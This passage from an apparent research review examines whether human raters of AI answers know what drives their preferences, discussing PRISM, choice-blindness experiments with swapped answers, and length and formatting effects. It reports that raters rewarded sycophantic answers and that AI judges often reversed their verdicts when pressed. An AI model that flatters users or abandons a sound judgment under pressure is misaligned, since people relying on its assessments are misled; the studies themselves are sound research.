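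Weights captured from the first session predicted 84% of the choices in the second, and the weights people had stated in the first session predicted 82%. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Asking people what had mattered to them therefore predicted their later choices almost as well as analysing their earlier ones. Stated weights were also more stable between sessions, with an average correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.47 for captured weights. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of this difference to people applying their preferences inconsistently. So when a person's report disagrees with her choices, the cause may sometimes be erratic choices rather than a mistaken report.

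By contrast, a study of food choices suggests that people report their weights poorly, though the evidence is weak. In *What You Bring to the Table*, an undergraduate thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and explicitly rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had counted most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

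But 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights per person. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations indicated they needed many. Farber could not match more than half of the participants to any systematic strategy, so the attribute that appeared to count most in their choices may largely reflect noise. People may also have ranked the attributes by how much they think each ought to matter in food. Still, the thesis is a reason not to assume that the results for homes apply to every familiar kind of choice.

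### Attributes in a table and cues in prose

Morris and colleagues consider it a key limitation that their studies presented choices as tables of attributes. Most real choices don't come in that form, and the researchers think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute is less explicit.

A participant who reads that a home's kitchen is good only has to decide how much she cares about kitchens. A rater of AI answers first has to infer from the text how factual an answer is, then decide how much that should count. Morris and colleagues tested only whether people know about the second step. A rater could be as accurate as their participants about how much perceived factuality affected her score, and still not know that the headings had made the answer seem factual.

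An experimenter could test whether this difference matters by writing the same nine facts about each home into an ordinary advertisement. Readers would then have to find the attributes in the text, as raters do. If their reports became much less accurate, that would mean the table accounted for some of the accuracy in the original studies.

The studies also provide little evidence about influences outside the table. The fitted model had a weight for each of the nine attributes but no term for whether an option was on the left or the right. The researchers randomised the order of the two homes and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. These are sensible precautions in a study of how people value attributes, but they remove position, the cue that shoppers denied being influenced by in the stockings experiment. Someone could score 0.90 for self-insight in this task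 and be unaware that she tends to pick the option on the right.

For this reason, the results don't contradict everything that Nisbett and Wilson argued. Kitchen quality is the kind of obvious influence that they expected people to report accurately. The comparison with observers counts more against their view, because it suggests that people know something about their own weights beyond what general beliefs would tell them. Morris and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which a subtle visual cue would change how people choose and researchers would check whether people could report the change. For AI outputs, researchers might put a few phrases of one answer in bold, confirm that this shifts raters' choices, and ask the raters what had changed in how they chose.

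Another difference is that every participant was instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing, so there was no comparison group to show how much the instruction helped. Some theories in clinical psychology hold that people become aware of a mental process only if they attend to it while it is happening, and Morris and colleagues propose testing whether this kind of guidance improves accuracy. A rater comparing two answers about tax law is thinking about tax law, and she has little reason to watch how she is making up her mind unless someone asks her to.

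The effect of repetition is harder to assess. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that 100 similar, low-stakes choices may lead people to use simple strategies that are easy to report, although repetition could also make choosing habitual and so harder to report. Paid annotators also make long runs of judgments, but on more varied material. Kitchen quality means much the same thing in every table, while a good answer to a request for a poem has little in common with a good answer about drug interactions. A rater may well weight cues differently for the two, and if so, a single set of stated weights would describe neither accurately. The models for homes and films assumed that each person's weights stayed the same throughout.

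Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because any error in the models makes people look less accurate than they are. That reasoning applies to the task they ran, but it gives no minimum for tasks in which people have to find the attributes themselves.

The results should carry over best when raters score an answer on several named attributes before giving an overall score. These raters have filled in something like the table themselves, and they may be able to say quite accurately how much each attribute counted. The attribute scores could still be wrong, since a rater who already likes an answer may score its factuality too high, much as the students' opinion of the teacher affected their ratings of his accent.

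## Stated priorities and actual ratings in the PRISM dataset

PRISM participants scored AI answers on named attributes only after picking a favourite. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries and deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Because guidelines can supply raters with ready-made reasons, PRISM is better suited than most commercial rating work to studying whether raters know what drives their judgments.

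The opening survey asked participants about seven attributes: factuality, helpfulness, good writing, safety, creativity, coverage of several viewpoints, and fit with their own values. They moved a slider to show how strongly they agreed that an AI model should, for example, be factual and informative. They later used the same seven attributes to score their top-rated answer and explain their choice. The researchers asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial.

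Kirk and colleagues found that people's reasons for choosing an answer correlated strongly with how well they thought it had performed, except on safety. Both the reasons and the performance judgments correlated only weakly with the priorities people had stated in the survey. Chen and colleagues tried to explain why.

These priorities are less directly tied to particular judgments than the stated weights in the home and film studies. People in those studies described choices they had just made, whereas PRISM participants stated their priorities before they had rated anything. A participant whose ratings depart from her priorities may have misjudged herself, but she may also have changed her mind or wanted something different from a particular conversation.

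### Cues that went with higher scores

Chen and colleagues compared each answer only with the others that the same person had scored for the same opening message. If the four scores average 50, an answer with a score of 70 counts as 20 points above average. If they average 80, it counts as 10 points below. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

score = average for this message + Σ (weight × cue) + language model effect + position effect + error

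The language model effect accounts for some AI models being better than others overall, and the position effect for where the answer appeared on the screen.

Each weight below is the change in score, in points, when a cue increased by one standard deviation, which measures how much answers to the same message typically differed on that cue.

| Cue | Weight | Related item in the survey |
|---|---|---|
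| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusal language, such as "as an AI" | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Good writing |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 | Safety |

Length had the largest weight, even though PRISM's designers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length wouldn't distort people's preferences.

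The researchers measured seven cues meant to match the surveyed attributes and five with no counterpart in the survey. The AI model's identity and the answer's position accounted for 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Adding the seven matched cues raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five others instead raised it to 23.1%. The five cues missing from the survey were therefore at least as closely related to the scores as the seven matched ones.

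Later in each conversation, participants scored pairs of answers from the same AI model, so differences between models could not explain the results. Longer answers still scored higher, but by only 1.84 points per standard deviation of length. The weights from the opening answers predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of these pairs, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

These weights are associations, and nobody asked participants whether length had affected their scores.

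### Three measures of the same attribute

Chen and colleagues tested whether an attribute counted for more in the scores of people who gave it higher priority:

weight for this person = average weight + γ × stated priority

If γ is zero, people who say they value factuality reward it no more than anyone else. People rated the importance of factuality at about 89 out of 100 on average and helpfulness at 90, which left little room for them to differ. The researchers therefore expressed each priority relative to the person's average across the seven attributes.

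They measured the attributes in three ways, and the result depended heavily on which one they used. The last column gives the average γ across all seven attributes.

| Measure | How it worked for factuality | Match with priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Count numbers and capitalised words within sentences | 0.00 |
| Combination of cues | Weight all twelve cues by how well each predicts that people will find an answer factual | 0.33 |
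| Other people's perceptions | Average how factual other participants found their chosen answers from the same AI model | 0.85 |

Most of the text proxies were only weakly related to participants' perceptions. People didn't find answers with more numbers and names noticeably more factual, or answers with more warnings noticeably safer. Only the proxies for good writing and coverage of viewpoints clearly tracked the perceptions they stood for. The match of zero is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge, since someone who rewarded factuality had no reason to reward numbers and names.

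The researchers used a random half of the participants to work out how people perceived each AI model, then tested the other half's priorities against those perceptions. Using each participant's own perceptions would have been more natural, but participants had scored the attributes only for their favourite answer, so the researchers couldn't compare how factual someone found the winning and losing answers.

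The match of 0.85 is clearly different from zero but small on a 100-point scale, since someone whose priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher gave it less than one extra point of weight. The combination of cues fell between the other two measures, but did not differ significantly from either after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence is therefore much stronger for a difference between the two extremes than for a steady rise.

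The AI models people perceived as good on one attribute tended to be the ones they perceived as good on all of them, so participants might simply have been rewarding generally good models. To check, the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute. The average match fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs when they tested this measure on its own.

The match between participants' stated priorities and their actual ratings was strongest for helpfulness and good writing, at about 1.5 and 1.4, and close to zero for fit with the participant's own values. The weak match for values makes sense, because one person's view that an AI model reflects her values is a poor guide to whether it reflects someone else's.

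### Requests for shorter answers

Participants also wrote a few sentences after each conversation about what had been good, bad or missing. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests about length and found that 7% of participants, or roughly 100 people, asked for shorter answers, while 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones.

People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. In the fitted model, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would have a length weight about six points lower than someone who made no requests, enough to cancel out the average weight of 5.56. When the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, the difference was 3.5 points, so people were not merely describing ratings they had already given.

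Raters' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length. Their absolute ratings of importance predicted it somewhat, mainly because people who rated fit with their own values as more important rewarded length less. The researchers had not expected this and offer no explanation for it.

So at least some raters can say something accurate about a concrete cue, in this case one they brought up themselves. But raters can want shorter answers without knowing that length changed a particular score. Their requests had no detectable relationship with the length weight in the same conversation, possibly because participants were commenting on the whole exchange while the analysis covered only the opening answers. The requests seem to reflect a general taste more than they explain individual ratings.

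The search was also inaccurate. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about a quarter of the flagged requests were not of that kind, and the researchers estimated that the search had missed around four in five genuine ones. The search therefore cannot show how many participants had a view about length, or whether those who never mentioned length knew that it was related to their scores.

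### Reasons and perceived attributes

The reasons people gave for a choice were much more closely related to what they perceived than to anything the researchers measured in the text. Citing an attribute as a reason had a standardised association of 0.55 with thinking the answer had performed well on that attribute, compared with 0.03 for the matching text proxy and 0.045 for length.

Participants also distinguished between attributes. For example, those who said that coverage of viewpoints had mattered tended to rate the answer especially highly on it. The link was weakest for safety, at 0.20, compared with 0.58 for viewpoints.

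This is the best evidence in PRISM that raters' stated reasons aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the reasons are true. Participants answered both sets of questions after the conversation, in nearly the same words. Someone who has just called an answer very factual is likely to say that this helped it win, whether or not it did. Nisbett and Wilson would expect the same result, since factuality is a plausible reason for preferring an answer. If participants had also scored the losing answers, researchers could at least have checked whether the winner scored higher on the attribute people cited.

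Reasons like these are therefore of limited use to a developer who wants to know which cues affect ratings. For example, when an answer was chosen because it seemed helpful, its layout may have been part of the reason. When the researchers compared chosen answers with rejected ones, lists and headings were the cues most strongly associated with perceived helpfulness. Chen and colleagues recommend analysing the cues directly as well as collecting reasons.

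### Differences between individual raters

To measure raters' self-insight, researchers first need a reliable estimate of how each rater actually judges. Chen and colleagues found that people differed consistently in how they weighted five of the twelve cues, most of all length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight for length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The standard deviation between conversations was also 0.17.

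But the researchers could not tell who those people were. They randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights from each half. The correlation between halves averaged only 0.02 across the twelve cues. They would expect a correlation this low from so little data, because even in simulations with real differences of the estimated size, it was no higher than 0.044 for any cue. A typical participant gave at most about two dozen opening scores to estimate twelve weights, whereas Morris and colleagues had 100 choices per participant to estimate nine.

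The reasons people gave were far more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between halves. But people can consistently give a mistaken reason, and PRISM has too few ratings per person to show whether any participant did.

The lack of data also limited attempts to predict people's ratings. A statistical model with the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of held-out pairs in the right order. Adding personal information improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points. One of the two sources that achieved this was people's written feedback about length, formatting and refusals. Combining stated priorities with the cues lowered accuracy by 0.23 points. A more flexible model gained 1.11 points without using any personal information.

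The home buyers in Cash and Oppenheimer's study stated weights for exactly the attributes they later saw, and those weights did predict their choices. In PRISM, by contrast, most of the researchers' text measures did not capture the attributes that participants perceived.

### Four explanations for the mismatch

Chen and colleagues consider poor self-insight as one explanation for the weak link between participants' stated priorities and their ratings. If it were the main cause, they would expect the link to stay weak even when they measured attributes as people perceive them. Instead, the link became stronger, which suggests participants had some idea of what they valued. The survey didn't cover whether they knew about the effect of length.

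Mismatched measures better explain the zero result, because most of the text proxies tracked people's perceptions poorly. But the mismatch may not account for the whole difference between 0.00 and 0.85. Other people's perceptions are averages over many raters, so they contain less random error than a count of phrases in one answer. They also come only from answers that somebody had already chosen as the best. The test with wrongly paired attributes makes general quality an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of measuring the right thing.

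Independent judges could help separate the two by scoring the factuality of every answer, including the rejected ones, without knowing participants' ratings. If priorities matched these scores well, averaging across an AI model's answers would no longer be needed to explain the result.

Context also contributes to the mismatch between stated priorities and ratings. The weight for length was 1.7 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the participant's own message. The penalty for refusal language was about 1.2 points smaller in controversial conversations. A single statement of priorities would not reflect these shifts, even if the participant knew exactly what she wanted in each conversation.

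Mismatched measures, averaging and context could together account for most of the gap between what PRISM participants said and how they rated, so the data don't show that raters are badly wrong about themselves. Even so, a developer could ask raters about seven sensible attributes and still learn very little about the cue most strongly related to their scores.

### PRISM participants two years later

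People's stated priorities seem fairly stable, which makes instability a less likely explanation for any gap between those priorities and their ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025 and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. Although they were using AI much more often by then, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47% edited theirs, but most of the edits were small.

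The participants then compared four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one on the pooled PRISM ratings and another in a similar way, but with an added component that learned from each participant's own ratings. A third received written information about the participant in its instructions, and the fourth was unmodified.

| Version | Share of first choices |
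|---|---|
| Trained with the participant's own ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Unmodified | 22.0% |
| Given written information about the participant | 17.7% |

So learning from someone's own ratings added little to learning from everyone's. After full conversations, participants scored the individually trained version 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. This small difference may reflect how few ratings each person had given, as may the small gains in prediction that Chen and colleagues found.

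Written information about the participants did not clearly improve ratings either. For some participants, this information covered only demographics, and they rated that version 52 on average. For others, it included a summary of their stated preferences and of past conversations that showed what they had liked. Their average rating was 59, about the same as for the unmodified version.

Length seems to be part of the reason. The version with written information averaged 262 characters in its opening answers, the unmodified version 306, and the two versions trained on ratings 355. An additional 100 characters, slightly more than the gap between the shortest and longest averages, was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the version with written information no longer did significantly worse than the unmodified one in people's choices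 and rankings.

Participants also gave higher scores to conversations that an AI grader rated as more sycophantic or more eager to form a relationship, even after the researchers controlled for length. Like the length result, this is evidence of what people reward, but not of whether they know they reward it.

PRISM-X also gives a rough measure of how inconsistent people's judgments are. After each set of conversations, participants ranked and scored the four versions. The version they ranked first was also the one they scored highest only 68.8% of the time. When a participant's ranking and scores disagree, even a perfect account of her preferences could not match both.

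### Readers choosing between passages of fiction

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar et al., 2025) collected many more choices from each person. Sixty readers first described their reading habits and rated the importance of twelve qualities, such as rich characters and skilful language. Each reader then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs. People wrote most of the passages, which were about 150 words long, and AI models wrote the rest.

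A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 75.7% accuracy. For the same readers, models that used stated tastes, either alone or together with the reader's choices, were between 51% and 62% accurate. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers concluded that stated tastes had limited value for predicting choices.

However, the 75.7% figure is probably too high. The researchers tested the model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the round with the best score on the test pairs. With ten pairs, the best of ten independent attempts at random guessing would average about 74%. Successive rounds of training are not independent, so the real inflation should be smaller, but it could still be large.

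A fairer comparison uses only methods whose reported score was not chosen as the best test result. A simple logistic regression trained on a reader's choices predicted further choices with about 62% accuracy. A language model given only the reader's stated tastes and demographics was 61% accurate. On these figures, what readers said about themselves was nearly as useful for prediction as 90 of their choices, although neither predicted very well.

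Even this may overstate how much the stated tastes help predict readers' choices. About two-thirds of the time, a language model with no information about the readers predicted which passage a majority would prefer. The 61% might therefore come largely from knowing what readers in general like. Chung and colleagues did not report how well a language model predicted an individual's choices without any information about her, and that comparison is needed to settle the question.

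They suggest that the questionnaire may not have covered everything that affected people's choices. The passages may also have been too short to show some of the qualities it did cover. A reader who says she cares most about a surprising plot has little chance to act on that preference when choosing between two 150-word extracts.

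## Raters who did not notice that their choice had been swapped

PRISM and *LiteraryTaste* cannot show that any particular reason is false, because nobody knows what decided a given choice. Choice blindness experiments avoid this problem by presenting the rejected option as the one the person chose and asking her to explain the choice. If she praises a feature that only the rejected option has, that feature cannot be why she preferred the other one.

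Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, first swapped people's choices using photographs of women's faces. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs and swapped the choice for three of the pairs. For these three, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. When the participant pointed to a face, he slid over the card hidden behind it.

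People noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Those with unlimited time to choose noticed more, but no more than 27% even with the less similar faces. Including swaps that people identified in an interview afterwards, the overall total was at most 26%. Nobody had told the participants to watch for errors, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. The 13% therefore applies to people with no reason to be suspicious, as is usually the case for raters on ordinary annotation websites.

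Some explanations fit only the face in the participant's hand. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman cited dark hair. Other explanations fit only the original choice, as when someone cited a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. A later language analysis by Johansson and colleagues found almost no differences between explanations of swapped choices and ordinary ones. The analysis found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so its methods were capable of detecting differences.

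### Swapped AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to AI feedback. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 20 pairs of short AI answers side by side and picked the better answer in each pair. The pairs came from a public dataset that Anthropic built for RLHF. After each of ten choices, raters saw a new page with a single answer, presented as the one they had picked, and were asked to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, it was the answer they had rejected. The pages omitted the other answer and the A/B labels, so raters could rely only on memory.

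Raters pointed out the error in only 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% counted as unnoticed (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). All 18 detections came from 11 of the 50 raters, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the interval suggests, because the interval treats the swaps as independent even though the detections were concentrated in a few raters.

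One rater compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The rater chose the answer explaining that people had associated the planet Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky, with the Devil. The justification page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky aside from the moon and the sun. The rater praised this answer as "specific and accurate" for stating how bright the object was. The chosen answer had also mentioned brightness, which may have made the rejected one seem familiar. But only the rejected answer compared the object's brightness with that of the moon and the sun, so that comparison cannot have been the reason for the original choice.

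Wu sorted all 200 justifications by which answer's content they matched.

| Type of justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits only the swapped answer | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Fits only the original answer | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
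| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications in the second row are the clearest cases of reasons that did not guide the choice. The rater who praised the list of steps had just rejected the answer that contained it. A developer who read only her justification would conclude that the list had helped the answer win.

However, more justifications fitted the original answer than the swapped one. Wu interprets these as a sign of implicit memory in people who could not identify the swap. A simpler possibility is that some raters missed the swap because they trusted the page and wrote their justifications from memory without rereading the answer. Their reasons described the answer they had chosen, but may not have been why they chose it. The rater who mentioned Columbus, for example, may have chosen that answer because it was longer.

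The counts are also less certain than they appear in the table. Language models sorted the justifications without knowing which swaps the raters had noticed, and Wu then checked the results by hand. When additional language models reviewed the justifications that seemed to fit the swapped answer, they reclassified 13, which is a lot for a category that ended up with 42. The raters also wrote about 300 justifications for choices that nobody had swapped. Sorting those the same way would have shown how often an ordinary justification happens to fit the rejected answer.

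### Noticing without saying so

In *Commentary on ‘How Something Can Be Said About Telling More’* (2006), Moore and Haggard suggested that some participants might suspect a swap but be unwilling to tell the experimenter. They also doubted that people cared much which face was more attractive, and argued that inventing a reason for such a trivial choice may be easier than accepting that one's action has had the wrong result. They proposed repeating the experiment with moral decisions.

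In their reply, Johansson and colleagues said that they had by then tested almost 500 people, many of whom were utterly surprised to learn about the swaps. They also noted that in the first experiment, when they described a study with swapped faces to people who had reported nothing, 84% said they would have noticed. That would be a strange thing to say if they had noticed and were hiding it. The researchers had also let supermarket shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched the samples. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than a fifth of the switches at the time.

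According to Wu, people in later experiments noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their stated moral and political attitudes as they happened. People therefore seem to notice more changes when the subject matters to them, but they still miss at least half.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, directly tested whether people notice swaps and stay silent. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer. In eight of 30 trials, the computer showed participants the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The participants mentioned 56% of these swaps. The researchers then told them about the swaps, showed them all 30 pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. The participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not clearly mentioned before, and seldom picked a pair that had not been swapped.

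Hindsight may have helped some of the 41, but 30 had described the swaps before the researchers revealed anything. In the original face experiment, by contrast, participants reported only one more swap when asked general questions about whether anything had seemed odd. Silent noticing therefore probably explains less of the card-trick result than of the computer result.

It may also explain less when the options are hard to remember. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned. They may have missed the rest, or noticed them and then forgotten which faces were involved.

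The researchers also measured pupil size, because pupils widen when people are surprised. In both experiments, pupils were wider after a swap than after a correct photograph, even when the participant said nothing. Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence that participants noticed swaps without reporting them. However, an earlier team that found the same effect attributed it to mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap. Pupil size alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The most informative cases would be swaps people neither mentioned nor identified later, but the first experiment had usable pupil data for only 16 of them.

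Of the ten people in the first experiment who never spoke up, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. If they knew it was the wrong one, they were playing along, so their explanations were not sincere and don't count as confabulations.

Some of the raters in Wu's study may have done the same. Nine people who had never pointed out a swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire after the task. Including the 11 who had spoken up, 40% of raters showed some awareness. The raters had no experimenter in the room to offend, but crowdworkers depend on having their work approved, and some may have thought it safer to write something than to complain.

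The two studies also defined noticing differently. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original choice as noticing, whereas Wu required an explicit statement that the answer was the wrong one. If all 69 justifications that fitted the original answer counted as noticing, the unnoticed share would fall from 91% to 56.5%. That is probably too low, since some of those raters may never have looked closely at the page, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on the definition.

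The 91% is not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong, because the raters had already made their choices before the swap, and nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation. Wu, who also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, argues that silent noticing makes no difference to RLHF because annotation platforms record only the label. That would be true if a platform mixed up raters' choices and relied on them to object.

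### Weak memories and weak preferences

To notice a swap, a rater has to remember which answer she chose. Two AI answers to the same question may share much of their content, and those in Wu's study were at most 500 characters long, which left little room for memorable differences. A rater could know exactly why she preferred an answer when she chose it and still not recognise it a few seconds later. Missing the swap would then be a failure of memory and would not show that she lacked insight when she chose.

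A rater who did not notice the swap may also have had only a slight preference. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice. Some who did not report it said the two pictures had been very similar or the decision had been close. Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of their decisions may have been close too. A rater who barely preferred one answer might reread the other and decide it is just as good. Her justification could then be an honest account of what she now thinks, even though it does not explain her earlier choice.

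Such changes of mind can last. Wu cites experiments in which swapped faces influenced people's later choices and reversed political answers shifted their voting intentions. This suggests that at least some people are not just playing along to be polite. If a platform displayed the wrong answer by mistake, asking a rater for reasons could also affect their later judgments.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI models acting as judges, all older than today's strongest models. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, the next message calmly referred to the other answer as the model's choice. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But the models' explanations were still in the conversation, whereas the human raters had no such record to look at. When the first reply contained only the choice, four models accepted the error significantly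 more often, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the message stated the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, thirteen models switched in a median of 91.4% of cases.

### Reasons for a swapped choice and the cues behind the real one

The strongest evidence in Wu's study is the 42 justifications that fitted only the swapped answer. Whether the raters had forgotten their original choice, changed their minds or decided to play along, they wrote plausible reasons that had not guided that choice. Justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as ordinary ones and took about as long to write, so a developer couldn't use length or writing time to filter them out.

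Even a reason that a rater makes up on the spot is more likely to be right when the page shows the answer she actually chose, because that answer has the features she preferred. As with the faces, the swaps also do not show which cues drove the original choices, and Wu did not vary the answers' length, layout or tone.

An experimenter could combine the two methods by adding a numbered list to one randomly chosen answer in each pair, without changing its content. If raters chose the answers with lists more often, the list would be a known influence. The experimenter could then swap some of the choices before asking for reasons. Raters who mentioned the list only when they could see it would probably be describing what they saw. Mentioning it after a swap had removed it from view would be better evidence that raters remembered something about how they had chosen.

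## Length and formatting, and the reasons raters write down

Responses with lists and headings win more often in ordinary votes, where no experimenter has added the formatting. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven preference datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. In the LMArena votes, using headings, lists and bold text was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, with length held constant. Refusing the user's request was associated with a win rate 31 points lower.

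### Finding the differences between two answers

Chen and colleagues chose the twelve cues in their PRISM analysis in advance, but Movva and colleagues wanted a method that would also find cues nobody had thought of. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four for any one pair.

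At this stage a feature was only a number. To interpret it, the researchers showed a language model five pairs in which the feature was especially strong and asked it to describe how the answers differed. A second model then used this description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the description only if these labels correlated with the feature's values.

They brought in the votes last. For each feature, they fitted

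P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

where z is how much more strongly the feature appears in A than in B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Because the equation includes ℓ, β describes answers of equal length, and lists get no credit for the extra words that often come with them. The 19 points are the gap in predicted win rate between having more formatting than the other answer and having less. If the two cases mirror each other, the more formatted answer wins about 59.5% of the time.

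The regression doesn't adjust for which AI model wrote each answer, so in LMArena, formatting may partly be a sign that a better model wrote the answer. Another dataset, Community Alignment, avoids this problem because a single model wrote all four answers to each prompt. In that dataset, using paragraphs instead of bullet points was associated with a win rate 48 points lower, though Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

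Formatting could still be correlated with some other difference in content, and the researchers say they can't be sure that any of the features they studied caused the votes. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, so the results describe conversations in which taste can affect the votes most.

Refusals had the largest effect on votes in the LMArena data, but many voters could probably have reported this effect correctly, because a refusal is easy to notice and is an obvious reason to vote for the other answer.

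A rater can also give the right reason for a judgment without naming the feature that a regression identifies. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability was associated with a win rate 34 points lower, even though three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, the problem seemed to be that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A rater who wrote that such an answer strayed from the question would have given the true reason without mentioning sustainability.

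### Changing the length or the layout

Movva and colleagues held length constant, so their figures don't show how much people reward it. In PRISM, length had the largest weight of any cue. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and AI judges on multilingual answers. Both slightly favoured the longer answer, people a little more than the AI judges. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened when one answer was more than 100 words longer.

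People may not favor longer answers as much as AI judges do, so evidence about AI judges should not be taken as evidence about people. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusted an AI judge's verdicts for length, and the resulting ranking of models was closer to LMArena's, which is based on human votes.

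Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested people and reward models on the same rewritten answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model lengthen an answer to a one-sentence question and then shorten the result, with instructions each time to change only the length. Three crowdworkers compared the long and short versions of each answer. Among the 89 pairs with a clear majority, people preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time, while reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time.

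Reward models chose the version with the more structured layout 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

The human result for length is weaker than the one for structure. The published agreement rates imply that all three crowdworkers agreed on 14 of the 89 length pairs, compared with 40 of the 95 structure pairs. The rewriting also changed more than length. In the researchers' example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became one about 30 minutes of daily aerobics, "muscular fortification" and cortisol. The new sentence makes extra claims and is much harder to read, and either difference could have affected the crowdworkers' choices.

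The questions may also have mattered. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier research in which users often preferred short answers for simple tasks. One-sentence questions are often simple.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, made a milder change by having a language model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers without altering the content. People's ratings of the answers' quality did not drop. These ratings were a check that the rewriting had done no damage, and they give no sign that people reward padding for its own sake.

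### Legal work with the lengths reversed

Lawyers usually preferred longer answers. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted an AI model to produce legal work at three levels of quality (intermediate, good and excellent) and asked practising lawyers to compare the results. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality piece 66.9% of the time, but that piece was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a preference for length could explain the result.

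To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge pairs they had seen before. They kept the excellent piece in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a new version, which was longer than the excellent piece by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent piece had 1,000 words and the old version 600, the new one had about 1,400. Over 300 comparisons, the excellent piece's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

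Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original advantage went with length. Let L be the number of percentage points that length adds to the win rate, and Q the number that everything else adds. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L, then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length would then account for about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage, though the confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 94%.

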